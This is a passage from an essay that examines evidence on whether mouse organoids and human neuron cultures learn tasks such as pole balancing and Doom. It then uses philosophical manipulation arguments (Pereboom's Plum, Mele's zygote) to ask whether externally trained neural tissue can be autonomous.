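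The statistics have the same weakness as DishBrain's. The team reports a p-value of about 0.001 for the difference between coached and random cycles in alternating sessions, but the calculation assumes that cycles were independent, and neighbouring cycles resembled one another. The advantage of coaching over no signal is still unlikely to be due to chance, since 21 of 92 coached cycles were proficient, compared with 3 of 131 cycles without a signal.

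### Whether the tissue changed

Brainoware's score could rise just because its readout improved, a problem the pole experiment largely avoids. The encoder and decoder follow fixed formulas, the coach is inactive during an episode, and its training pulses go to units other than those that receive the angle or move the cart. In one experiment, balancing time rose from about 10 seconds to over 60, with no training pulses during those 60 seconds. If an organoid balances better late in a cycle than early, its responses have probably changed.

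Robbins and colleagues also examined how one organoid's output related to the pole's angle. The relation was inconsistent in early episodes but by late episodes approached an S-shaped curve centred on the vertical, so that the push depended on which way the pole leaned. DishBrain's average scores can't show this kind of relation. However, the evidence comes from a single organoid, which the team chose because it did well.

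The experimenters' choices account for part of the performance. If an organoid never kept the pole up for more than 10 seconds in its first cycle, they picked different input and output units. The success rates therefore describe organoids whose units had already passed a test, and an organoid with randomly picked units would presumably do worse. Across 30 experiments, the strength of the direct connections, measured beforehand, accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance. Some of what looks like skill was therefore in the tissue before training. But reselection doesn't easily explain why the same organoids did better in coached cycles than in cycles without training signals, since both used the same units.

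A drug experiment offers more direct evidence. According to a figure caption in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026), treatment with NBQX and APV abolished the learning. Both drugs block receptors for glutamate, the main chemical neurons use to excite one another. APV blocks NMDA receptors, which are needed for many lasting changes in the connections between neurons. NBQX blocks AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast excitatory signals.

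The result shows that the improvement depends on communication between neurons, which is evidence against an electrical artefact like the one found in DishBrain's pilot study. It is weaker evidence for plasticity, because blocking AMPA receptors may stop the input units from exciting the output units at all, and an organoid then couldn't balance the pole even if it had learned how. Brainoware's drug test raised a similar difficulty. Blocking only NMDA receptors would leave more of the ordinary signalling intact. If organoids then balanced the pole normally at first but didn't improve, plasticity would be the likely explanation for the improvement seen without the drug.

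Work with human organoids makes that explanation more plausible. In *Long-Term Potentiation and Closed-Loop Learning in Paired Brain Organoids*, repeated stimulation produced a lasting increase in the tissue's responses, and a drug that blocks only NMDA receptors prevented it. Organoids can evidently have the necessary mechanism, but this doesn't show that the mouse organoids used it to balance a pole.

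### What was left after a rest

After 45 minutes without the task, the mouse organoids' performance returned to baseline, according to UC Santa Cruz. A change that lasts a quarter of an hour is still a change, but the return to baseline narrows down what kind it was. Robbins and colleagues mention short-term facilitation, a temporary strengthening of connections that neurons have just used, as one possible mechanism. A temporary shift in how readily the neurons fire would also fit.

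An organoid may lose its skill during each rest but remain easier to train for a few hours. That would reconcile the return to baseline with the finding that performance rose and fell over several hours. The team found no steady upward trend over those hours, so the organoids were not gradually mastering the task.

The coach, however, apparently kept its record between cycles. Robbins and colleagues plot the values of particular signals across an entire experiment with several cycles, which suggests that the software carried them over from one cycle to the next. If so, the coach began each new cycle with a list of the signals that had worked, even though the organoid retained little or nothing from the last one. The software may then have been the part of the hybrid system that learned over the longer term.

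Researchers could check this by resetting the coach's values during a rest. If the organoid recovered its skill just as fast afterwards, something useful must have survived in the tissue. If it recovered more slowly, the memory was at least partly in the coach.

Haussler expects lasting improvement to require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn. His group is planning longer training. UC Santa Cruz's *learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids* (2025) describes a project to explore the human brain with a system that would train and maintain organoids over long periods, using chemicals as well as electrical signals. Haussler has also said that replacing robotic controllers with lab-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human. We can't infer from the mouse results how human organoids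 would respond to the same coach.

### Who learned what, and whose goal it was

The coach learned which signals tended to come before long episodes. That is useful for training this organoid with these electrodes, but copying all the coach's values into another computer wouldn't enable that computer to balance a pole, because the values don't specify which way to push the cart.

The organoid acquired a temporary relation between the pole's lean and the direction of the push, which the coach lacked. Nobody programmed that relation, and the team doesn't know exactly which connections produced it. So the organoid contributed more than the organoids in the Braille study, where only the classifier improved.

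It is less clear that the organoid learned from the consequences of its own activity. The procedure disturbs the tissue when performance drops and leaves it alone when performance improves. A network that merely changed a little with each disturbance would drift until it happened to balance the pole well, then stay that way because the disturbances stopped. The software would be selecting the network's state, much as a person might tap a faulty radio until the sound clears, without the radio learning what the person wanted.

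Robbins and colleagues found that organoids did somewhat better even with random signals than with none, and concluded that organoids can learn something from generic feedback when it follows a drop in performance. They acknowledge that high-frequency stimulation might also help regardless of when it arrives. A yoked control, with signals copied from another organoid's sessions, would help to separate these possibilities.

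The goal of keeping the pole up is in the software, as the quantity *R*, which the experimenters defined as time balanced. If they had rewarded the coach for short episodes instead, it would have favoured signals that made the organoid drop the pole sooner. Nothing in the results suggests that the organoid would have been worse off.

The organoid might have had one stake in the outcome, the amount of stimulation it received. In earlier experiments, researchers stimulated cultures until the neurons gave a desired response and then stopped, and some have proposed that neural networks learn whatever makes the stimulation end. The pole's encoder happens to send the two input units a total of about 2 pulses per second when the pole is upright and nearly 10 when it is about to fall. An organoid that tended to reduce its stimulation would therefore have a reason of its own to keep the pole up.

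But the organoids that received no training signals had the same encoder, and only 2.3% of their cycles were proficient. If the tendency exists in this tissue, it wasn't enough for the organoids to learn the task in 15 minutes. An experimenter could test it further by reversing the encoder, so that an upright pole brought the most pulses, and checking whether coaching became harder.

Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved in the study, told UC Santa Cruz that these circuits have "no goals to pursue" but can still be pushed toward solving a control problem. His description seems fairer than the phrase "goal-directed learning" in the paper's title, if "goal-directed" means that the organoid valued the outcome. The title is accurate in the weaker sense that the training was directed at a goal. The experimenters chose that goal and encoded it in the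 coach's formula, and the mouse tissue behaved in a way that served it for a few minutes at a time.

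## Neurons playing Doom on a commercial biological computer

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of a system that connected about 200,000 human neurons to Doom, a 1993 shooting game in which the player moves through corridors, avoids damage and kills enemies. Trained software worked on both sides of the tissue throughout the game, whereas the coach in the pole experiment was idle whenever the mouse organoid was playing. The demonstration is weaker evidence of learning by neurons than DishBrain was, even though Doom is far more complicated than Pong. Nobody has published the tests that would separate what the cells learned from what the software learned.

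### The CL1 and its cells

The CL1 keeps a neural culture alive on its electrodes, and its pump can replace the nutrient medium automatically. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). The neurons are grown from the skin or blood cells of adult volunteers, according to HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons Just Learned How To Play*. Cortical Labs reported using 200,000 neurons for Doom, a quarter of the usual number in a CL1 culture.

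Sean Cole, a programmer from outside the company, built the connection to the game in about a week. He published the code with explanatory notes (Cole, in *doom-neuron*). Documentation on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals, reproduces parts of it. These sources give default settings, but the run in the video may have used different ones.

### From the screen to the electrodes and back

The encoder is an artificial neural network that receives the game's screen and the distances to nearby walls. Ten times a second, it chooses a current between 1 and 2.5 microamps and a pulse rate between 4 and 40 per second for each of eight electrodes. (The extract on Mintlify sets each burst to a single pulse. If that is right, the chosen rate makes no difference, and only the current can carry information about the game.)

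The software then counts spikes in eight groups of electrodes. Seven groups have names such as "move forward", "turn left" and "attack", and the eighth consists of the electrodes that deliver the encoder's pulses. The decoder is a linear readout like the one in the imaginary example with three neurons. It scores each of 54 combinations of walking, sidestepping, turning and shooting, and a higher score makes a combination more likely. The group names don't constrain the decoder, which can learn to turn left when the "attack" electrodes record many spikes.

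The culture also receives training signals through other electrodes. Under the default settings that Mintlify lists, a good result triggers 20 pulses per second at three electrodes, and a bad one triggers 60 per second at three others. In the digit experiment, the faster pulses marked success. Some events, such as killing an enemy, have their own electrodes. Taking damage can also trigger four seconds of unpredictable pulses.

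The software makes the feedback for events stronger when the outcome is surprising, which it measures like this:

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward the program has just recorded, *V* is a prediction of future reward from the old situation *s* or the new one *s′*, and *γ* is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. In Mintlify's example, a kill with a prediction error of 8 triggers 50 pulses per second instead of 20. Another artificial network, running on the computer, calculates *V*. The free energy account of DishBrain concerned input that the culture could not predict, but here the error measures what this network failed to predict. A culture could therefore receive strong feedback for an event to which its activity had already adapted.

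### What the software learns

The encoder and decoder learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that makes a choice more likely if it led to a better result than expected. Programmers usually train artificial networks by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Nobody can do that calculation through living cells, but PPO needs only the probability of each choice and the result that followed.

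The program plays 2,048 steps, which takes about three and a half minutes at ten steps per second. It then works out an advantage *A* for each choice, meaning how much better things went than the value network had predicted, and adjusts the networks to increase this quantity:

$$L=\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right) \qquad \rho=\frac{\text{new probability of the choice}}{\text{old probability of the choice}}$$

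The function "clip" keeps *ρ* between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the decoder selected a left turn, which had a probability of 0.10, and the advantage was 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes *ρ* equal to 1.2 and *L* equal to 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 makes *ρA* equal to 3, but *L* stays at 2.4. Because *L* stops increasing, one batch of results is less likely to change the program's behaviour drastically.

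Cole was therefore training three networks (the encoder, the decoder and the value network) while the feedback may also have been changing the tissue. He argues that "the CL1 is doing the learning" because, in the video, the move was a linear function of the spikes and the decoder had zero bias, meaning no built-in preference for any move. This restriction prevents the decoder from playing without input, but the encoder and decoder could still learn the game together. The encoder could learn to send a strong pulse through one electrode when an enemy is on the right, and the decoder could learn that the resulting spikes mean "turn right". The neurons would only have to respond differently to different pulses, as the human organoids in the Braille study did without any training.

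The decoder also counts spikes at the electrodes that deliver the pulses. In DishBrain's pilot study, pulses sometimes registered as false spikes. If that happened here, some of the encoder's information could reach the decoder without passing through any neurons.

### How well it played

Journalists reported that the neurons had "learned" to play Doom, and Cortical Labs claims on its website that its neural systems need minimal training data "to master complex tasks". The performance in the video is far from mastery. In the video, Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs says the neurons play "a lot like a beginner" and often die in the game (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* also describes the play as clumsy.

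Cole's notes contain no scores or learning curves, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no peer-reviewed report of the demonstration. Loeffler's more specific claim, that the company has "solved the interface problem", is easier to accept. The system can send a game's state into a culture as pulses and convert the culture's response into moves, which is an engineering achievement whether or not the neurons learned anything.

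Buntz's sceptical article relies on Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", which means that it begins to play the game by itself. But Cole was describing an optional decoder with an extra layer, tested on random simulated spikes, rather than the simpler one in the video. Buntz also quotes a comment in the code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". In context, this means that the game and the artificial networks run on a separate machine, and it is not evidence about what the cells do.

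### Tests that would divide the credit

Engineers find out which part of a system is responsible for its performance by removing or replacing one part and seeing how the score changes. This is called an ablation. The table gives invented scores for six tests and three possible explanations of the same performance. Random moves would score 10.

| Test | Decoder learned a fixed routine | Encoder and decoder learned, tissue relays | Tissue learned |
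|---|---|---|---|
| Living tissue, software in training | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Silence in place of spikes | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Random numbers in place of spikes | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Replayed recording of earlier spikes | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Unchanging artificial medium, software in training | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Software frozen at a score of 20, tissue continues | 20 | 20 | 30 |

A decoder that follows a fixed routine, such as turning in circles and shooting, scores the same whatever signals it receives from the electrodes. Replacing those signals with silence, random numbers or replayed spikes reveals such a routine. Replayed spikes are the best test because they keep the natural rhythm and number of spikes and remove only their relation to the current game.

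None of these three tests can distinguish tissue that learned from tissue that merely relays signals. Each cuts the connection between encoder and decoder, so performance would fall in either case. The tests in the last two rows can tell the two apart. An artificial medium with fixed responses can relay but cannot learn, and freezing both encoder and decoder leaves only the tissue free to improve. In practice the result might well be a mixture, with the frozen system rising from 20 to 23, say. Showing that the improvement came from the feedback would still require a yoked control.

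Cole reports that silence and random numbers both resulted in "zero learning". With silence, this had to happen, because when every spike count is zero and the decoder has no bias, all 54 combinations score zero and are equally likely, however long the training lasts. The code that Mintlify reproduces has no setting for replays.

He also reports that the reward continued to improve when he froze the encoder. This may be the most important result in his notes, but he gives no figures and doesn't mention freezing the decoder in the same test. If the decoder was still training, it could have produced the improvement. Cole also argues that the neurons aren't static, since the same pulses evoke different spikes later in training. That is probably true, but the change may not have helped. The encoder and decoder might have spent part of their training compensating for it.

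Journalists at R&D World ran the two available ablations with no neurons attached. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes 451 games on one machine and 150 on another. On the first machine, 27% of games with the "intact" signal scored above a chosen threshold, compared with 7% with random numbers and 8% with silence. The player killed nothing in any condition. Buntz takes the gap as a sign that the system is not just software "masquerading as wetware", though he acknowledges that only a test with living cells could show that neurons learn.

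I think the result supports a more sceptical conclusion. None of these games used living cells, yet the intact signal still did better than both ablations. A gap of this kind can therefore appear when no neuron has learned anything, so finding the same gap with a living culture would not be evidence that the culture had learned. The intact signal presumably came from Cortical Labs' simulator, whose spikes Cole describes as random. Spike counts can be larger than the replacement values, which lie between 0 and 1, so the decoder may have learned a useful behaviour faster with the intact signal.

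### A simpler task with better controls

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, comes closer to the right test, but with a much easier game. The researchers used 26 cultures of human neurons on CL1s to move a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid in search of "food". The neurons received one of three signals (food to the left, food ahead, or food either to the right or behind), and the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. The encoder, decoder and feedback were fixed within each trial.

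An optimisation program first searched 1,296 encoder settings over more than 4,000 hours, and the team identified 12 that gave consistent improvement. In games of 150 moves, cultures with the best settings scored 3.6 times as much as replayed spontaneous activity when playing without a break, and 5.6 times as much when playing with rests. The cultures also did 18% to 25% better than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm given the same small amount of practice.

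With the best settings, the agreement between signal and correct move rose over five episodes. It stayed roughly flat when Zhou and colleagues used nutrient medium without cells or shuffled which electrodes stood for which move. This is good evidence that the living cells contributed. It is less clear that the feedback taught them, because the team sorted the settings by score before comparing trends. If the cultures' responses just drifted, those that drifted toward the right moves would score well and show a rising trend, while those that drifted away would score badly and show a falling one. The team found this pattern, but they also report that the best settings worked on other cultures in other sessions, which counts against drift as the explanation.

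Even if the neurons did learn within each trial, the optimisation program found the conditions that allowed them to. The program resembles the coach in the mouse experiment, but it worked over weeks instead of minutes.

### Living tissue as a rented service

Researchers can use a CL1 without owning one. Schottlender and colleagues used the Cortical Cloud, a service that lets customers send pulses to cultures in Melbourne and receive the spikes over the internet. Info San Pedro's *Crean una computadora con neuronas humanas vivas que aprendió a jugar Doom*, an Argentine news report, gives the price as $300 a week. Customers' tasks vary widely. LogicalHacking's *YAWNING-TITAN* (2025) adapts a simulator for training computer-security software to exchange signals with neurons. *Assembloid Agency* (2025) proposes a plugin that would let game designers train living tissue with ready-made reward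 templates.

FinalSpark, the Swiss company whose human organoids the Braille team used, opened its platform to outside researchers earlier. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes four arrays with four forebrain organoids each. Over four years, the company tested more than 1,000 organoids and extended their life on the electrodes from a few hours to up to 100 days. In 2023, 36 academic groups proposed projects, and FinalSpark accepted eight free of charge.

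The platform can also deliver a chemical training signal. The team added dopamine to the nutrient medium in an inactive form, bound to a molecular "cage" that ultraviolet light breaks open. The software stimulated one organoid through eight electrodes in turn, counted the spikes this evoked, and switched on the light for 0.8 seconds if the count had increased. It repeated this 240 times over five hours, and the count generally rose.

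Jordan and colleagues call the dopamine a reward, but point out that a single experiment can't show that the procedure caused the rise. Dopamine or light might have made the neurons more excitable regardless of timing. A yoked control would test this, as would using the light without dopamine. Calling the dopamine a reward also assumes a lot. In an animal, dopamine reinforces behaviour through particular circuits, and releasing it into the fluid around an organoid doesn't recreate them.

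Renting makes it obvious that the goal comes from outside. One customer might train a culture to approach enemies, and the next might train it to avoid them by changing a few numbers in a reward formula. As with DishBrain, the tissue could still have goals of its own. But if a culture's apparent goal changes with every customer, we should look for any standard of its own in something that stays the same between customers.

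The arrangement also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule out that earlier stimulation affected later trials, which were only two minutes apart. A customer who rents a culture that somebody else has trained faces the same problem and needs a record of the culture's history. On FinalSpark's platform, all research groups share the database of recordings, but each group's programs are private. A group could therefore look up an organoid's earlier activity but not the task or reward that had produced it.

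A customer who pays by the week has a reason to stimulate the tissue for as many hours as possible, which creates a conflict of interest. Schottlender's team voluntarily let its culture rest after each session. Jordan and colleagues found that older organoids need stronger currents to fire, so a customer who wants steady results from an ageing organoid may have to keep increasing the stimulation. *CP²N²* (2026) proposes software that would check a culture's health, supervision and recovery time before granting access, and refuse or reschedule the session if they fell short. Its developers have tested it only with simulated tissue.

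Such a check protects the culture as equipment, and it could also protect the culture for its own sake if that turned out to matter. Someone would still have to decide which tasks and rewards are acceptable. Local rules did not require ethical approval for FinalSpark's study, because the cells came from established commercial lines. *Biocomputing* reports that both companies work with bioethicists, and lists donor consent and tissue ownership among the open concerns. For example, someone who donated blood cells for research may not have expected a stranger to rent neurons made from them for a video game.

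## Manipulated persons and the argument from external control

In most of these experiments, software outside the tissue helped determine what the cells did. Anyone who thinks this rules out autonomy can draw on a large philosophical literature about manipulation. In its central cases, a person kills someone after others have tampered with his brain or designed his character, and philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible.

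The disagreement is part of a wider one about determinism, the thesis that the facts of the remote past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists think people could act freely and deserve blame even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists think they couldn't. Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist at Cornell University, devised the best-known set of manipulation cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes his argument as a kind of litmus test for compatibilist theories.

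### Professor Plum

Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons in all four cases, and only the causes of his selfishness differ. The compatibilist Michael McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises the versions that Pereboom published in 2001:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by a radio-like technology. They produce his every mental state, moment by moment, as he reasons his way to the murder.
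2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him directly afterwards.
3. Plum's home and community trained him strictly to be just as selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world and turned out just as selfish.

In every case, Plum also meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. He acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would have decided differently given certain other reasons, and he can regulate his conduct by moral reasons.

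Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when scientists produce his every thought. He then compares this case with three others. In the second, the scientists program Plum in advance, which only delays the effect of their work. In the third, strict training gives him the same character by more familiar means. In the fourth, deterministic causes act on everyone, not just Plum. If none of these differences matters, Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

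McKenna puts manipulation arguments in a general form, roughly as follows:

1. A person whom others manipulate in a certain way into doing something is not free or responsible in doing it, even if he meets the compatibilist's conditions.
2. There is no relevant difference between this person and a normal person whom past events determine to do the same thing.
3. Therefore the normal person isn't free or responsible in doing it either.

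Pereboom argues for the conclusion as the best explanation. On his view, Plum is excused in each case because factors beyond his control determined his decision, so the manipulators are dispensable. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr describe a related case in which a freak electromagnetic storm passes over the house of a sweet-natured woman called Natalie while she sleeps. She wakes up with a killer's values and murders her neighbour. If Natalie isn't to blame, this kind of excuse doesn't require a manipulator.

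The original argument is weakest in the case of constant control. If scientists produce every one of Plum's mental states, he may not be an agent at all, in which case his lack of responsibility has nothing to do with determinism. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore has the scientists press a button once, just before Plum begins to reason. This makes Plum's reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he decides to kill White, which he wouldn't otherwise have done. Pereboom compares the effect to that of a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without stopping them from being agents.

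Pereboom specifies a dose. The scientists calculate that 15 units of egoism will be just enough, and because more would be expensive, they induce exactly 15. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16. The manipulation is therefore not irresistible, because Plum would have resisted it in slightly better circumstances. Eddy Nahmias objects that readers probably assume the scientists would have increased the dose. Pereboom replies that we can suppose their equipment can't go above 15. It is also useful to ask whether a coach would adjust its methods until it got the intended result.

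### Mele's zygote

In Alfred Mele's case, nobody interferes with a living brain. A goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic universe, so she can create a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring it about. Ernie then lives his life without further intervention. Bernie is just like Ernie and does the same thing at the same age, but nobody planned it.

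The first premise of Mele's argument is that, because of how his zygote came about, Ernie is neither free nor responsible. The second is that there is no relevant difference between Ernie and Bernie. The conclusion is that determinism rules out responsibility. Mele takes no side between compatibilists and incompatibilists, but he suggests that a compatibilist who wants to resist the argument should say that Ernie is responsible.

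In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer considers parents, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about the future. He argues that their intentions don't affect whether Ernie is responsible for something he does thirty years later. I find this persuasive for parents who can only hope their intentions are fulfilled. Diana is more troubling because she can't fail, but Bernie's future is exactly as fixed as Ernie's, so her certainty seems to add little beyond making the determinism vivid.

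### Structure, history and the hard line

Those who give what McKenna calls a hard-line reply deny that the manipulated person lacks responsibility, while those who give a soft-line reply point to a relevant difference between him and ordinary people.

Harry Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends on the structure of a person's will when he acts, particularly whether he wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and not on how he came to be that way. If a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, Frankfurt thinks that person is responsible for what the character leads him to do. His reason is that all of us are "inevitably fashioned and sustained, after all, by circumstances over which we have no control".

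On this view, whether a person is responsible at a given moment doesn't depend on their past, just as an object's weight doesn't depend on its past. Fischer and Mark Ravizza think history does matter, as it does for a sunburn, which has to have been caused by the sun. Both comparisons appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fischer and Ravizza require that the person act from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons in a sane pattern. Suppose Matilda is enjoying a waltz and would stop for $1,000 but not for $100. If she also wouldn't stop for $1,001, something is wrong with the way she responds to reasons.

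They add that the mechanism must be the person's own. She makes it her own by coming to believe that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly blame or thank her for them. She must form these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through brainwashing.

De Marco and Cyr discuss a case of Mele's in which Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values overnight with those of a killer named Chuck. The next day she murders a neighbour. Chuck deliberately made himself wholehearted about cruelty when he was younger, so he is responsible for his character in a way that Sally isn't for hers, even though their values now match.

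A sufficiently thorough manipulator could also produce the process by which someone comes to own her way of deliberating. Fischer accepts this, and holds that Plum can be responsible if he was designed at the start of his life but not if scientists intervene directly. Pereboom replies that one press of a button leaves Plum with as much ownership as a man who behaves badly because his team lost. If every momentary outside influence took away ownership, hardly anyone would own anything they did. This reply gives Fischer a strong reason to move toward Frankfurt's hard line.

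Mele's own historical condition is more modest. A person isn't autonomous in acting on values she can't shed if she acquired them in a way that bypassed her capacity to assess them. This gives a reasonable account of why good parents and teachers differ from the psychologists who worked on Sally. A child can eventually question what her parents taught her, but Sally had no chance to question anything. (It doesn't help with Ernie, who had no capacities to bypass when Diana made his zygote.)

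McKenna thinks compatibilists who look for a relevant difference only delay the problem, because an incompatibilist can always redesign the case to remove it. He prefers to work through Pereboom's sequence backwards, starting with ordinary determinism. In that case, Plum feels remorse or pride, resents people who wrong him and has had a normal moral education. An open-minded person should at first be undecided about whether Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between one case and the next, she should remain undecided all the way back to the manipulated Plum.

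In the 2014 paper, McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility. De Marco and Cyr report that he made a bolder claim in 2004. He held then that people manipulated by others in mid-life are just as responsible for what they do afterwards as unmanipulated people are, but are responsible for fewer things, since they aren't responsible for their new characters.

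McKenna also concedes that the manipulation cases should make an undecided person somewhat more inclined toward incompatibilism. He responds with the case of Ann, whose parent died slowly in the early days of chemotherapy, when the treatment was brutal. Ann grew up determined not to waste her life. She didn't choose the experience that gave her this value, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for acting on it. Pereboom admits that cases like Ann's count against his position.

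We have some reason to trust our reactions to Ann's case more than to Plum's, because cases like Ann's are common and cases like Plum's are imaginary. But Ann could reflect on her new value over many years. Her case shows that causes beyond our control needn't undermine us, but it is weaker evidence about someone whom a scientist can still control.

### Whether Plum acts at all

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, distinguishes direct intervention from other manipulation for a different reason. He argues that Plum doesn't perform the action of deciding when scientists press the button. He starts from Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads your intentions from your brain and then produces the nerve impulses that carry them out. Your arm moves just as you intended, but whether and how it moves is now up to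 the neurophysiologist. Buckareff thinks Plum is in the same position, because he intends to make up his mind but the scientists do it for him.

On Buckareff's view, a machine that someone programmed to secure a particular outcome undermines agency in the same way as the scientists do, because it carries out its designer's intentions. A prosthesis that takes over from damaged brain tissue is different, since it has become a working part of the person and serves whatever decision he is trying to reach.

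Buckareff may well be right about Peacocke's example. He is less convincing about the single press of a button, because Plum still weighs his own reasons afterwards, as a man in a foul mood does. The presence of a second agent also seems to matter less than he suggests. He notes that Pereboom would excuse Plum even if the machine that manipulated him had arisen spontaneously, and most people who excuse Sally would presumably excuse Natalie. But the distinction between a device that serves the agent and one that serves somebody else is still useful, however one judges Plum.

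### What carries over to neural tissue

Plum is a person with reasons, and the dispute is about whether manipulation removes the responsibility he would otherwise have. McKenna defines free will as an ability of persons and insists that a fair case must give Plum the psychological depth that a puppet lacks. A mouse organoid balancing a pole isn't a candidate for responsibility in the first place. It can't want to be moved by a certain desire unless it has desires. Its pushes came to depend on which way the pole leaned, but responding to a stimulus is different from responding to a reason, which is what Matilda does when she considers the money.

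Tissue that has no reasons lacks personal autonomy whether or not anyone has trained it. So Pereboom's view of Plum, even if correct, doesn't imply that training deprives an organoid of personal autonomy, and Frankfurt's view doesn't imply that a trained organoid has any. Mele's condition doesn't apply either, since a training algorithm can't bypass critical capacities that the tissue doesn't have.

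A person may also be responsible without being autonomous. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has suggested that when we react to manipulation, we are noticing a loss of autonomy, and he thinks responsibility doesn't require autonomy. Someone who holds Plum responsible could therefore still agree that he isn't autonomous. This makes it even harder to draw conclusions about neural tissue from judgments about blame.

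The cases are more useful for separating different kinds of outside dependence. A being can depend on outside causes for its dispositions (what it tends to do in given circumstances), on an outside controller for each act, or on outside support for survival. Dependence for survival plays no part in the Plum cases but matters a great deal in a laboratory. The table shows how these kinds of dependence vary independently.

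| System | Outside causes shape its dispositions | An outside controller settles each act | It needs artificial support to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum under constant control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plum after programming or strict training | Yes | No | No |
| A patient on a ventilator | Yes, as with everyone | No | Yes |
| Human or mouse culture with fixed feedback (DishBrain) | Yes | No | Yes |
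| Mouse organoid with an adaptive coach | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tissue whose output neurons software stimulates directly | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

Fixed feedback, as in DishBrain, resembles a strict upbringing with very simple rules. The software applies the same rule after every hit and miss, whatever the kind of culture, and the paddle's movements in between depend on the culture's activity.

An adaptive coach has more control because it changes its methods according to the results. Nahmias thought readers were assuming that Plum's scientists could do the same. If a different organoid had needed different signals, the coach would probably have come to favour those. Its timing also resembles the scientists' single press of a button, since the signal lasts a fraction of a second and comes just before the next attempt. But Plum's scientists know exactly which decision will follow, whereas the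 coach influences how the organoid tends to respond, and the organoid then responds without it. The coach has no information about any particular push of the cart, and even with continuous coaching, fewer than half of the mouse organoids' sessions met the researchers' standard.

Neither the coach's unreliability nor noise in the organoid's neurons is enough by itself to make the organoid independent. If there had been a small random chance that Plum would faint before deciding, nothing would have guaranteed what he did. De Marco and Cyr point out that people still tend to excuse a manipulated person in cases like this.

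Direct stimulation would be quite different. If the software stimulated the mouse organoid's output units whenever the pole began to fall, forcing the right number of spikes with each burst of pulses, the pole would stay up. The organoid would contribute only the spikes it was forced to produce. Richard Taylor, whom McKenna quotes, imagined in 1963 a physiologist who makes a man raise his hand or pull a trigger by pressing buttons that produce the will to do so. Taylor called the man a perfect example of a puppet. The organoid would be even more of a puppet, since the software would not even have to produce a will.

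All the closed-loop experiments send pulses to the tissue during the task, so we need to distinguish information from control. I think the difference depends on whether something outside the tissue selects each pulse for the response it will produce. In the pole experiment, the encoder represents the pole's angle by a fixed formula, and it would send the same pulses whether they led to a good or bad push. In the Doom system, training adjusts the encoder to send whatever pulses lead to more reward. If the human neurons there only relay signals from the encoder to the decoder, the software selects the moves ten times a second, and the system may be closer to constant control than the coached organoids are.

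The premise that what depends on outside manipulation isn't autonomous is plausible when a controller determines each act, but much less plausible when the tissue depends on training for its dispositions. If Pereboom is right, determinism leaves everyone without the freedom that deserved blame requires, so it gives no special reason to single out organoids. If Frankfurt is right, the origin of a disposition doesn't matter. Mele, Fischer and Ravizza think some origins matter, but for reasons that concern capacities only persons have.

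### Life support and the standard of success

Someone could accept all this and still object that neural tissue lacks autonomy in a more basic, biological sense. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Francisco Varela contrasts autonomy with control. An autonomous system is organised so that its processes keep producing the network they form. A controlled system is governed from outside, and an observer judges its behaviour correct or mistaken by comparing it with the output somebody wanted. A pole-balancing organoid looks like a controlled system in this sense.

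Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio develop the idea in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). They call something a constraint if it channels a process without being used up by it over the relevant period. Blood vessels, for example, channel the blood that the heart pumps. They deliver the oxygen that the heart muscle needs, and they in turn need the circulation that the heart maintains. An organism is autonomous when its constraints depend on one another in this way, so that together they maintain the organisation they belong to. It still depends on energy and matter from outside, as every organism does.

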